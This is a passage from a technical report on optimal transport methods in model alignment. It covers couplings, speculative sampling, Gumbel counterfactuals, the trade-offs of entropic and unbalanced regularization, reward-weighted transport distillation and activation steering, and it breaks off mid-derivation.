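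Even if we record the prompt alongside each answer, comparing the combined distributions can understate how much the answers to each prompt have changed. Suppose two prompts are equally common, "sudden headache, the worst of my life" and "headache after a long day". The reference model sends the first person to hospital and recommends a painkiller to the second, while the new model does the opposite. Let the distance between the two prompts be 0.1, since their embeddings are similar, and the ground cost between the two answers be 3. The transport cost is 3 for each prompt separately, but only 0.1 for the combined distributions, because the old behaviour can be turned into the new one by leaving both answers unchanged and swapping the prompts.

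*Y-Diagonal Couplings* (2023) shows that, in general, the Wasserstein distance between two combined distributions is at most the average of the distances for each condition (here, each prompt), because joining the separate couplings gives one valid coupling for the whole. The combined distance can also be smaller than that average, so the paper allows only couplings that leave the condition unchanged. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (2024) discusses a softer version, in which a large scaling factor raises the cost of moving between conditions. In the headache example, any factor above 30 restores the cost of 3.

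A rare failure can be hard to see even in the correct average. If a model reverses its answer to one emergency prompt in a test set of 1,000, the average total variation per prompt rises by at most 0.001.

### Speculative sampling

The least-change coupling is already in wide use for a different purpose. Speculative sampling speeds up a large language model by letting a small one write a draft, which the large model then checks several tokens at a time. The procedure works as follows for a single token, where p is the small model's distribution and q is the large model's:

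1. Draw a token y from p.
2. Keep y with probability min(1, q(y)/p(y)).
3. If y fails this test, draw a replacement from the tokens that are more likely under q than under p, in proportion to the increase q − p.

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) includes a short proof that the result follows q exactly. Step 2 keeps each token y with total probability min(p(y), q(y)), and step 3 adds the remaining q(y) − min(p(y), q(y)). The probability of a change is therefore the total variation distance between p and q, which is the minimum for any coupling, as *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) also proves.

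*SpecTr* (Sun, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as optimal transport with the 0/1 ground cost. The same steps work for complete answers. If the reference model's headache answers are the draft and the target is the earlier 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, step 2 rejects only the overdose advice. Step 3 replaces it with the painkiller, water and hospital answers in the proportions 5:2:3, which reproduces the coupling table at the start of the report.

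This coupling changes as few answers as possible, but it draws every replacement from the same mixture, regardless of what the rejected answer was about. If the target also removed some of the water advice, a person whose water advice was replaced would be as likely to get a hospital warning as a person whose overdose advice was replaced.

Working token by token also changes complete replies more often than necessary. Suppose the old model writes "Rest" as the first word with probability 0.5 and then "now" with probability 0.8, while the new model writes "Rest" with probability 0.8 and then "now" with probability 0.5. Both models give the reply "Rest now" with probability 0.4. The token procedure keeps each word with the smaller of its two probabilities, so it keeps the whole reply with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A coupling of complete replies could keep it with probability 0.4.

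### Fine-tuning does not define a coupling

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's distribution of answers to a prompt, but it does not determine which new answer replaces which old one. Neither does training with a transport penalty. WPR computes a coupling at every token but uses it only to set the penalty, and the trained model does not use the coupling when it generates answers.

A question such as "What would the new model have said here?" therefore has no answer until someone supplies a coupling. One way is to give both models the same random numbers. The method from Daliri and colleagues uses Gumbel sampling. The software draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each possible answer i, and each model returns the answer with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is that model's own probability for the answer. Each model still gives every answer with the correct probability,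 but the shared numbers make the two models tend to choose the same one.

Daliri and colleagues derive an exact formula for how often the two choices agree. For the headache shares it gives 87.3%, so about 12.7% of answers change. The formula also implies that agreement is at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation. Here that lower limit is 81.8%.

Sharing random numbers does not fully determine which old output becomes which new one, because the result also depends on how each model uses the numbers. Another correct sampler draws a single number between 0 and 1 and gives the answer whose interval contains it, where each interval's length is the answer's probability. Suppose the intervals run in the order painkiller, water, hospital, overdose. Removing the overdose advice lengthens the painkiller interval and shifts the water and hospital intervals toward 1. Numbers from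 0.88 to 0.90, which used to give the hospital answer, now all give the water answer.

| Coupling | Answers changed, out of 1,000 | Old hospital warnings that remain warnings, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Least change | 100 | 20 |
| Shared Gumbel numbers | 127 | 18.2 |
| One shared number, answers in the order above | 220 | 0 |
| Independent | 501 | 0.4 |

All four rows have the same old and new distributions. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two samplers can have identical probabilities and still give different results for what a model would have written. They justify using Gumbel noise by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making, so the choice remains a convention.

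The convention does have a useful property called counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If the sampler originally chose A, it chooses A again, because A has become more likely relative to B. In the headache example, everyone who received the painkiller answer keeps it for the same reason. A few hospital warnings change even though their probability is still 0.02, because the painkiller answer has become more likely relative to them.

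Ravfogel and colleagues used shared noise to look for side effects of changes to a model. They took a sentence from the original model, worked out random numbers that could have produced it, and replayed those numbers in the changed model. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. On 500 unrelated Wikipedia-style sentences, the edited model's text differed from the original by 10–15% in edit distance, the smallest effect of any method they tried. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the new versions said Rome. Other details also changed. One original sentence said that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, while the new version said that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. Some of these differences follow from an earlier changed word, since every later word depends on it.

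The same technique makes comparisons between models less noisy. If the reference headache model and an identical copy draw their answers independently, the answers differ 55% of the time, but if they share random numbers, the answers always match. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found that sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to compare models on standard benchmarks by up to 75%. This requires no extra computation, because both models can be run with the same random seed, but they need the same vocabulary, which a fine-tuned model and its reference usually have.

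Average benchmark scores depend only on each model's own distribution, so the coupling affects how many samples are needed to compare models but not the values the scores converge to. Win rates can depend on the coupling because a judge compares one answer from each model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, shared and independent sampling can produce different rankings even with unlimited samples. Reporting a win rate therefore involves choosing a coupling, usually independent sampling.

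*Gumbel Machine* (2026) writes new versions of student essays by changing the score requested in the prompt and replaying the recorded noise. An adjustable setting controls how closely the new essay follows the old one.

### What training selects when nobody chooses

An editor or an image converter takes the old output as its input, so it always pairs old outputs with new ones, even if nobody chose the pairing. In *Distribution-Conditioned Transport*, Fishman, Gowri and colleagues (2026) examined which pairing training produces. They trained networks to turn one two-dimensional cloud of points into another, using thousands of bell-shaped clouds, and compared three training losses. Flow matching trains a network to move points gradually along paths from the source to the target. The other two, energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance, compare only the finished cloud with the target.

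All three losses reached the target about equally well, with final errors of 0.019 for flow matching, 0.021 for energy distance and 0.022 for sliced Wasserstein. But flow matching roughly shifted each cloud as a whole, so a point on the left of the old cloud stayed on the left of the new one. The other two losses swapped the coordinates, so a point's horizontal position in the old cloud determined its vertical position in the new one. If one axis had stood for tone and the other for truth, a network trained with either of these two losses would have mixed them up while still matching the target.

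The coupling inside the Wasserstein loss links the network's outputs to samples from the target. It does not involve the old points, so the loss does not penalize the network for moving them far. This is why the loss did not select the pairing that moves points the least.

Fishman and colleagues corrected the swap by adding a penalty on the squared distance between each old point and its new position. Keeping the penalty constant raised the error from 0.022 to 0.028 for sliced Wasserstein and from 0.021 to 0.042 for energy distance. When they reduced the penalty to zero during training, the networks kept the unswapped pairing and the errors were 0.020 and 0.018, so the penalty was needed only early on, to steer training towards the right solution. The experiment used simple artificial data. A penalty on movement also helps only if keeping points near their old positions preserves what matters.

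For some purposes, any pairing will do. Users of an image generator, for example, don't care which noise sample becomes which picture. In *AlignFlow*, Kong, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain that any valid coupling of noise and data can in theory train a correct generator, and they choose one that makes generation faster.

### Information that identifies the right map

Shrestha and colleagues prove that one known pair, an old output and its correct new version, can be enough to identify the map. The bell curve suggests why. Reflecting it about its mean moves every point except the mean, so one correctly paired point anywhere else rules the reflection out.

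Their theorem needs strong assumptions. The correct map must be smooth and invertible, and each input coordinate must influence only some of the output coordinates, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the other inputs. A further technical condition excludes degenerate cases. Among the invertible maps that match the target distribution and fit the known pair, the method selects the one with the fewest such influences. The proof first shows that this sparsity leaves only maps that reorder the coordinates or transform them one at a time. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number, and a randomly chosen pair then eliminates all the wrong ones with probability one. They report that, in practice, up to ten pairs are usually enough for 128-by-128-pixel images.

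Without such assumptions, one known pair does little to determine the others. Even if the developers of the support assistant know the correct polite version of one rude answer, an editor could get that answer right and still match all the others to the wrong polite versions. The theorem also does not apply directly to text, because text has no smooth coordinates and many rude wordings may share one polite version.

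Another approach uses the same map to match several groups separately. Shrestha and Fu build on their earlier proof that this identifies an invertible map if the groups are "sufficiently diverse", meaning that for any two separate regions of old outputs, at least one group gives the two regions different probabilities. Two groups can be enough to meet this condition, which ensures that swapping any two such regions would change at least one group's distribution.

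In the support example, suppose that 90% of billing answers and 40% of technical answers are true, and that the polite target has the same percentages. Suppose also that the editor turns a share a of true answers into false ones and a share b of false answers into true ones, regardless of topic. Keeping billing answers at 90% true requires 0.9a = 0.1b, and keeping technical answers at 40% true requires 0.4a = 0.6b. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both equations, so the editor can't change whether any answer is true. The developers need to know each answer's topic, but not which answers are true. The argument fails if the editor can recognize the topic and use different shares for each, because each equation then constrains only one topic's shares.

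Training can also miss the right map even when the data determine it. Shrestha and Fu show a case with two groups of points whose straight paths to their targets cross halfway. Ordinary flow matching learns one direction for each place and time, so at the crossing it averages the two directions and sends each group to the other's target. The combined distribution still looks right, but a few known pairs held out of training would reveal the error, because nearly all of those points would land in the wrong group.

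## Setting the regularization

Most transport methods have one or more strength settings that developers call regularization. The word covers three different things.

| Setting | What it controls | What it protects | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | How widely the coupling spreads each old output over new ones | Speed and stability of the computation | The pairing of old and new outputs |
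| Deletion and creation | Whether all the probability has to move | Training against outliers and unlucky batches | Rare answers that lie far from the rest |
| Distance penalty | How far the trained model may drift from the reference model | The reference model's abilities and variety | The change that training was meant to make |

### Smoothing the coupling

Exact transport is slow. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, noted that the computing time grows faster than the cube of the number of outputs, and that one comparison over a few hundred outputs could take more than a few seconds. Cuturi's remedy was the entropy term that Wasserstein Policy Regularization also uses. With ε as the weight of that term, the smoothed coupling minimizes

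Σ π(x, y) c(x, y) + ε KL(π ‖ P×Q),

where P×Q is the product coupling, which pairs old and new outputs independently. As ε approaches zero, the solution approaches a cheapest coupling. As ε grows, it approaches the product coupling. To compute it, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from the table K(x, y) = exp(−c(x, y)/ε) and, as in Wasserstein Policy Regularization, rescales the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the old and new distributions.

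In the support assistant example from the previous section, half the answers are true and half are false, both before and after the change. Keeping an answer's content costs 0, and switching between true and false costs 1. With k = exp(−1/ε), the table K has 1 on the diagonal and k elsewhere. Each row sums to 1 + k, so rescaling the rows to sum to 1/2 gives a coupling that keeps a share 1/(1 + k) of the answers and switches a share k/(1 + k). The columns then also sum to 1/2, so the algorithm stops.

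When the two kinds of answer have equal shares, regularization affects them equally. Now suppose that 2% of answers are hospital warnings, both before and after reshaping, and that replacing a warning with an ordinary answer, or the reverse, has a transport cost of 1. The product of the two off-diagonal entries divided by the product of the two diagonal entries is k², and rescaling rows and columns doesn't change this ratio. If s is the probability that moves from warnings to ordinary answers, then s² = k² (0.02 − s)(0.98 − s). Solving for s gives the last column below.

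| ε | Equal shares: answers switched | 2% warnings: warnings switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 27% | 88% |
| Very large | 50% | 98% |

At ε = 0.5, 12 of the 20 warnings become ordinary answers, and 12 ordinary answers become warnings. Only 2.4% of all answers change, so the damage would be hard to see in an average over all answers.

The share switched also grows with the number of possible answers, because each wrong destination receives a little of the probability. With n equally likely answers and a cost of 1 between any two, the share is (n − 1)k / (1 + (n − 1)k). At ε = 0.1, this is 0.005% for two answers, 4% for 1,000 and 31% for 10,000.

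Smoothing can still be useful when only the distance matters. Cuturi classified handwritten digits with fewer errors using the smoothed distance than using the exact one. An ε of one ninth of the median ground cost usually worked best. The task did not require using the coupling to choose which image should become which.

Zhu and colleagues' survey of transport in reinforcement learning recommends choosing ε "on the same scale as typical values of the ground cost". Taken literally, that is too much smoothing for anyone who relies on the pairing. In the balanced example, an ε equal to the cost of a switch moves 27% of the answers. The survey also warns that a very small ε makes the algorithm slow and numerically unstable. Computing with logarithms helps, because exp(−c/ε) can otherwise round to zero.

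### Averaging the destinations

A coupling may send one old output to many new ones, but a training procedure often needs a single destination. Barycentric projection uses the average:

T(x) = Σ π(x, y) y / P(x), summing over y.

Averaging an output's destinations requires outputs that can be averaged, such as images or vectors. The average of two good answers may not be a good answer. A full course of either of two antibiotics may cure an infection, while half a course of each may not. If half of an image's destinations show a face turned left and half show one turned right, the average is a blur. The same problem arises when developers use a blurred coupling to build a map for a model's internal activations.

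Averaging also reduces variety. If the true answers in the support example are at position 0 and the false ones at position 1, then with ε = 1 the averages are at 0.27 and 0.73. The distance between the two groups falls from 1 to 0.46, even though the old and new distributions are identical. Training towards these averages would pull the groups together when no change was needed.

The debiased Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this shrinkage. Write OT_ε(P, Q) for the minimum of the smoothed objective. Then

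S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

*One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence to train an image generator. Training moves each generated image along the difference between two barycentric projections, one onto the target distribution and one onto the generator's own. When the two distributions are equal, the projections are also equal and the images do not move.

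The correction depends on how developers estimate the second projection. If they compare a batch of generated images with itself, each image matches itself at zero transport cost, so they underestimate the shrinkage. Han and colleagues therefore use a second, independent batch. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators, was 7.08 with two batches and 17.57 with one.

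Debiasing removes the average pull towards the centre but leaves the coupling as blurred as before. The model can also still get stuck. Suppose the target has two equally good answers, at −1 and 1, and the model produces only 0. The pulls towards −1 and 1 cancel, so the model stays at 0, which the target never contains. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any target that is symmetric about the model's single output. It is an open question whether training can reach such a state from an ordinary starting point.

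Shen and colleagues also varied ε in a debiased method for generating images. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

| ε | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.98 | 0.758 | 0.405 |
| 0.05 | 6.86 | 0.769 | 0.393 |
| 0.1 | 7.54 | 0.781 | 0.359 |

With more smoothing, individual images looked more realistic, but together they covered less of the real variety. Measurements with a second image encoder showed the same pattern. FID was best at an intermediate ε, so a developer who tuned ε on FID alone would have accepted some loss of coverage. Han and colleagues found FID values of 7.11, 7.08 and 7.26 at ε = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075 and called the method fairly robust to ε, but FID can barely change while precision and recall move in opposite directions.

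### Letting probability vanish or appear

Ordinary transport must account for every output in the data, including mistakes. Unbalanced transport lets the plan delete or create probability, with a penalty of *a* per unit deleted and *b* per unit created.

The per-unit costs of deletion and creation, a and b, set a maximum distance for transport. Moving an amount m of probability from x to y costs m·c(x, y), where c is the ground cost, while deleting it at x and creating it at y costs m(a + b). An optimal plan therefore never moves probability from x to y when c(x, y) is greater than a + b. Conversely, it never deletes probability at x and creates it at y when c(x, y) is less than a + b, because moving it would cost less. When the two distributions have the same total, unbalanced transport is ordinary transport with the ground cost capped at a + b. If a + b is so low that the ground cost between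 any two distinct points exceeds it, the total cost is (a + b) times the total variation and no longer depends on the geometry.

The cap limits the effect of outliers. Suppose one in 1,000 preferred answers is garbled text, at a ground cost of 50 from everything else. Ordinary transport has to send 0.001 of the probability there, which adds about 0.05 to the transport cost, compared with a total of 0.18 in the headache example. With the cap at a + b = 2.5, the garbled text adds 0.0025 and no answer moves towards it.

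But the hospital warning is at a ground cost of 3 from every other answer, so the same penalties exclude it from transport. The target in the headache example raises the warning's share from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers the overdose advice's share by 0.03. Under these penalties, the plan deletes 0.03 from the overdose advice and creates 0.03 at the warning instead of moving it. A method that trains only on the probability that moves would leave the warning's share at about 0.02. The rule depends only on distance, so it treats a valuable rare answer the same way as a mistake.

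Small batches add to the risk. If 2% of the model's answers are warnings, 62% of batches of 24 answers contain none. When the model's batch has no warnings but the batch of target answers does, none of the model's answers is close enough to move to a warning, so the target warnings have no effect on training. If the model stops giving warnings altogether, this happens every time the target batch contains one, so the transport term never brings them back.

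Many methods replace the fixed penalties with KL penalties, of strengths λ₁ and λ₂, on changes to the old and new totals. For an isolated pair of outputs with equal probability, the optimal plan then moves a share exp(−c/(λ₁ + λ₂)) of that probability. This share falls gradually as c grows, to 37% at c = λ₁ + λ₂ and 5% at three times that value. Partial transport instead fixes the total amount to move. If 2% of answers are warnings, a developer who sets this amount at 98% to discard suspected errors might discard the warnings.

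Han and colleagues trained generators on a set of faces that was 95% elderly people and 5% children. Their method, which uses ordinary transport, still produced children's faces, whereas an earlier method without transport constraints produced almost none.

Shen and colleagues point out that ordinary transport also reproduces chance imbalances in each batch. If one kind of image makes up 80% of a batch, the coupling pulls generated images of other kinds toward it to match that share. Unbalanced transport mostly leaves them where they are. This is right if the 80% arose by chance, but it leaves the generator's proportions wrong if 80% is the true share.

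One method solves the transport problem twice, fixing a different side each time and relaxing the other, then averages the two couplings, so every sample keeps at least half its weight. Over three runs of each method, this lowered the average FID from 7.07 with ordinary transport to 6.86, with standard deviations of about 0.06. Relaxing both sides at once was more fragile, and the most relaxed setting gave an FID of 7.17, slightly worse than ordinary transport.

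Precision and recall barely changed in the comparison at full training length, so it showed no sign of lost coverage. But training solved a separate transport problem for each image class, so relaxation could not delete a whole class. An alignment method that pools all prompts into one problem would not have this protection.

### Penalizing distance from the reference model

The distance penalty acts on the trained model, and its weight β sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given amount of drift. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the exponential tilt. A transport penalty has a different optimum, which we can derive exactly with a short calculation.

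The developer wants to maximize the average reward minus β times the Wasserstein distance from the reference model. Written with a coupling π of old and new outputs, the objective is

Σ π(x, y) [ R(y) − β c(x, y) ].

Only the old totals are fixed, so we can choose a destination for each old output x separately. The best destination is the y that maximizes R(y) − β c(x, y). An output therefore stays as it is unless another output's extra reward exceeds β times the ground cost of moving there.

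In the earlier headache example, the rewards were 1 for the painkiller answer, 0.9 each for water and the hospital warning, and 0 for the overdose advice. With the wording-based costs, the optimum is as follows.

| β | Painkiller | Water | Hospital | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

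With the transport penalty, any β between 0.1 and 1 removes the overdose advice and leaves every other answer with at least its old share. The exponential tilt could not do this at any β with these rewards. But as β falls further, the transport penalty lets other answers disappear abruptly. All the water advice is gone below 0.1, and the hospital warning is gone below 0.033. The warning lasts longer only because its assumed ground cost is high. If it were as close to the painkiller answer as the water advice is, both would disappear at the same β.

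The KL penalty therefore lets the model drop any rare answer with little penalty but prevents it from introducing a new one. With the transport penalty, the model can replace any answer with a nearby one, new or old, at a small penalty, but distant changes are penalized heavily. This calculation applies to whole answers and exact transport. Wasserstein Policy Regularization works token by token with smoothing, so it may not show such sharp thresholds.

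### Reward-weighted transport distillation

Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026), in *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, apply transport to whole outputs. They align image generators that turn random noise and a text prompt into an image in a single pass. Such generators do not provide the probability of an image, which rules out the usual KL penalty. Their method, RWTD, needs only sample images and a reward for each. A training step for one prompt works like this:

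1. Draw 24 images from the current generator and 24 from the frozen reference generator.
2. Within each group, weight the images in proportion to exp(strength × reward).
3. Combine the groups into one target, with 85% of the weight on the current images and 15% on the reference images.
4. Turn all images into vectors with a frozen encoder, and compute an entropic coupling from the equally weighted current images to the target, with squared distance as the ground cost.
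5. Find each current image's average destination, and train the generator to move its vector 20% of the way there.

The weight on reference images acts as a distance penalty. At 100%, the target is the exponential tilt of the reference generator. At 0%, each round tilts the previous round's result, so the generator concentrates more and more on its highest-scoring images. In an idealized version that reaches every target exactly, a reference weight of 15% guarantees each kind of image at least 15% of the share it would have under that tilt of the reference generator.

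On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours, counts and positions, RWTD raised the SANA Sprint generator's score from 0.73 to 0.80. Most of the gain came from positions, which rose from 0.54 to 0.73, while counting rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. RWTD also raised the score of a second generator, SDXL Turbo, from 0.55 to 0.61.

Wang and colleagues also trained SANA Sprint with different reference weights on HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. They measured diversity as the average perceptual difference (LPIPS) among 20 images for the same prompt.

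| Reference weight | HPSv2 reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.31 | 0.652 |
| 100% | 31.52 | 0.601 |
| 60% | 31.72 | 0.593 |
| 30% | 32.05 | 0.584 |
| 15% | 32.45 | 0.580 |
| 0% | 28.50 | 0.414 |

Lowering the reference weight from 100% to 15% raised the reward and slightly reduced diversity. Removing the reference images altogether eliminated a third of the original diversity and left the reward below its starting value. DRaFT, a method that follows the reward's gradient directly, reached a much higher reward of 37.02, but its GenEval score fell from 0.73 to 0.62, while RWTD's rose to 0.75.

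Wang and colleagues set ε to a tenth of the median ground cost, usually between 0.03 and 0.05. They tested different reward strengths, reference weights and step sizes, but not different values of ε. The closest they came to varying ε was an experiment that replaced the coupling with independent assignment, the limit of very large ε, and drew one destination for each image instead of averaging. PickScore, another model of human preference, fell from 23.02 to 22.70, below the untrained generator's 22.75. The match between image and prompt also fell below its starting level. Drawing one destination from the entropic coupling worked as well as averaging, so averaging did no visible harm here.

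RWTD does not use the debiased divergence. Each current image is one of its own possible destinations, at zero transport cost, but averaging could still pull the images closer together even if they all had the same reward. Some of the lost diversity may therefore come from smoothing rather than the reward. A training run with a constant reward would show how much diversity is lost to smoothing alone.

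### Choosing the strengths

The settings interact, so it is best to adjust them one at a time, starting with the coupling.

1. **Set the scale of ε.** Compute the ground costs for a typical batch and start with ε at about a tenth of the median, as both Cuturi's results and RWTD suggest. Then compare ε with the cost of the smallest change that must not happen. If the median cost is 0.3 but changing a dose costs only 0.03, an ε of 0.03 would switch 27% of doses in the two-answer example. Lowering ε or raising the cost of dose changes would fix this.
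2. **Inspect the coupling.** Label a few hundred outputs by content and add up the probability that changes label. The smallest possible amount is the total variation between the old and new label shares. If the coupling changes much more than that, halve ε and compute it again. Check each rare label separately, since the overall figure can hide it.
3. **Start without deletion.** Allow it only if there are known outliers or the batches are very uneven, and read a sample of what the plan deletes. The combined price has to exceed the ground cost of reaching the farthest kind of answer that must survive. If an outlier is closer than that, no price will separate the two, and someone has to remove the outlier from the data.
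4. **Set the distance penalty last.** Train with several weights and plot the reward against diversity and the share of each important kind of answer. Use at least one quality measure that training did not optimize.

Some software ties the deletion penalty to the smoothing parameter ε. Shen and colleagues set a ratio τ = ρ/(ρ + ε), where ρ is the strength of the penalty. With τ fixed at 0.985, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles ρ from about 3.3 to 6.6. A developer who wants to change only the smoothing has to adjust τ as well.

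| Setting | Symptoms of too little | Symptoms of too much |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | The algorithm fails to reach the right totals, or the coupling changes sharply between similar batches | The coupling resembles independent pairing, average destinations crowd together, and recall falls while precision rises |
| Freedom to delete | A few odd examples dominate the cost, and outputs move to distant groups to match one batch | Rare kinds of answer attract no probability, and the transport cost falls while their shares stay wrong |
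| Distance penalty | The training reward rises while diversity and other quality scores fall | The behaviour that training should remove is still common, and the reward hardly rises |

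## Applying transport maps to a model's internal activations

Training changes a model's output distribution by changing its parameters, whereas activation steering edits the vectors the model computes while it writes an answer and leaves the parameters unchanged.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. The last layer's hidden state for the newest token determines the probabilities of the next token. If software changes a hidden state halfway up the stack, later layers work from the changed vector, so the next-token probabilities change too. The model then draws a token from the new probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

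Developers who steer this way choose a target distribution for the activations, and the output distribution changes only indirectly. The effect is easy to calculate only at the end of the network. Suppose the probability of token i is proportional to exp(wᵢ · h), where h is the final hidden state and wᵢ is that token's vector. Adding a vector v to h multiplies each token's probability by exp(wᵢ · v), and the model then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is an exponential tilt of the next-token distribution, with wᵢ · v in place of the reward divided by β. Moving an activation therefore reweights tokens and does not turn one answer into another. Most models normalize h first, which makes the formula approximate, and earlier layers have no such formula.

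### The difference of means as a transport map

The most common form of steering uses two sets of texts, such as toxic comments (the source) and harmless ones (the target). Developers run the model on both sets and average each set's hidden states at a chosen layer to get the means m_S and m_T. During generation, they add α(m_T − m_S) to every hidden state, where α controls the steering strength.

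Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, explain when this is optimal transport. Suppose both sets of hidden states follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same covariance, so they have the same shape and differ only in their centres. Then the translation T(x) = x + (m_T − m_S) carries the source exactly onto the target. With squared distance as the ground cost, no coupling is cheaper, because an average of squared displacements is at least the square of the average displacement:

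E‖y − x‖² ≥ ‖E(y − x)‖² = ‖m_T − m_S‖².

The translation reaches this lower bound because it moves every point by the same vector. The argument works for any target that is a shifted copy of the source, Gaussian or not.

If the covariances differ, the optimal map between two Gaussians also stretches or shrinks the source distribution. The map is T(x) = m_T + A(x − m_S), where the matrix A turns the source covariance into the target's. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Adding only the difference of means sends the value 4 to 7, which is four standard deviations above the target mean, so later layers receive a value they have rarely processed. The Gaussian map sends 4 to 5, which is only two standard deviations above the target mean.

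### Linear-AcT

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Linear-AcT, a method that includes this rescaling. For each coordinate of the activations separately, Linear-AcT averages the values over the tokens of each text, sorts the source and target averages, pairs them by rank, and fits a line T(a) = ωa + β to the pairs by least squares. The slope ω is r·σ_T/σ_S, where σ_S and σ_T are the standard deviations of the source and target averages and r is the correlation between the two sorted lists.

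A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves:

a becomes (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 1, the activation moves all the way to its mapped value. By contrast, the strength α of an added vector has no natural upper limit, so developers have to search for a good value. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order and apply each map before fitting the next, because changing one layer alters the input to all later ones. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, they leave values outside the observed source range unchanged. They also tested Mean-AcT, which fixes the map's slope at 1 and therefore adds the difference of means at every layer.

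To measure toxicity, they gave two models 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. For truthfulness, they used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after the toxicity intervention. All numbers are percentages.

| Model and measure | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
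|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, toxic continuations | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-8B, toxic continuations | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Gemma2-2B, TruthfulQA | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU | 53.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.5 |

Both methods work, but the rescaling adds little. Only the TruthfulQA gain on Gemma2-2B is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Rescaling mattered more when Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about a given concept. Linear-AcT worked best near a strength of λ = 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found the concept in 87% of the sentences. Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5. The method also works on image generators. On SDXL, it raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the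 original prompt.

Rodríguez and colleagues list three limits of the maps: they are linear, they treat coordinates as independent, and they depend entirely on the sample texts. Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose two coordinates each take the values 1 and −1 half the time, and they are always equal in the source and always opposite in the target. Linear-AcT changes nothing because each coordinate already has its target distribution, even though the source and target have no point in common.

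### CHaRS

Toxic comments include insults, threats and attacks on ethnic groups, and their hidden states may lie in different regions. Abdullaev and colleagues designed their method, CHaRS, to move each region differently. It works as follows:

1. Sort the source hidden states into k clusters of similar vectors, and do the same for the target.
2. Compute an entropic coupling between the two sets of clusters, with the squared distance between cluster centres as the ground cost.
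3. Give each source cluster a displacement, which runs from its centre to the average of its destinations.
4. During generation, compute a weighted average of the displacements for each hidden state, and add α times the result. Large clusters and clusters near the hidden state get more weight.

The weights in step 4 are called routing weights. With a single cluster, CHaRS is the same as adding the difference of means.

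On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT reduced toxic continuations from 4.80% to 1.93%, and CHaRS reduced them to 1.23%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 3.43% to 1.80% with Linear-AcT and to 1.03% with CHaRS. On Gemma2-2B, it reached 0.67% with Linear-AcT and 0.53% with CHaRS, with overlapping spreads. In a test of generated images, 44 people chose the CHaRS image over the Linear-AcT image as the better sketch in 79% of comparisons and as the better match for a cyberpunk style in 54%.

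CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same covariance. Abdullaev and colleagues tried dropping this assumption and saw no improvement, possibly because they had too few samples to estimate the covariances. They did not compare CHaRS with the plain difference of means on toxicity, so the toxicity results do not show whether the clusters or the coupling helped.

### Why the coupling often makes no difference

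Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proved that the average displacement is the same whatever the coupling. Let pᵢ be the share of source hidden states in cluster i and μᵢ the centre of that cluster. Let qⱼ and νⱼ be the share and centre of target cluster j. A coupling π sends mass πᵢⱼ from i to j, so the displacement of cluster i is

Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼ νⱼ − μᵢ.

Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up over the source clusters gives

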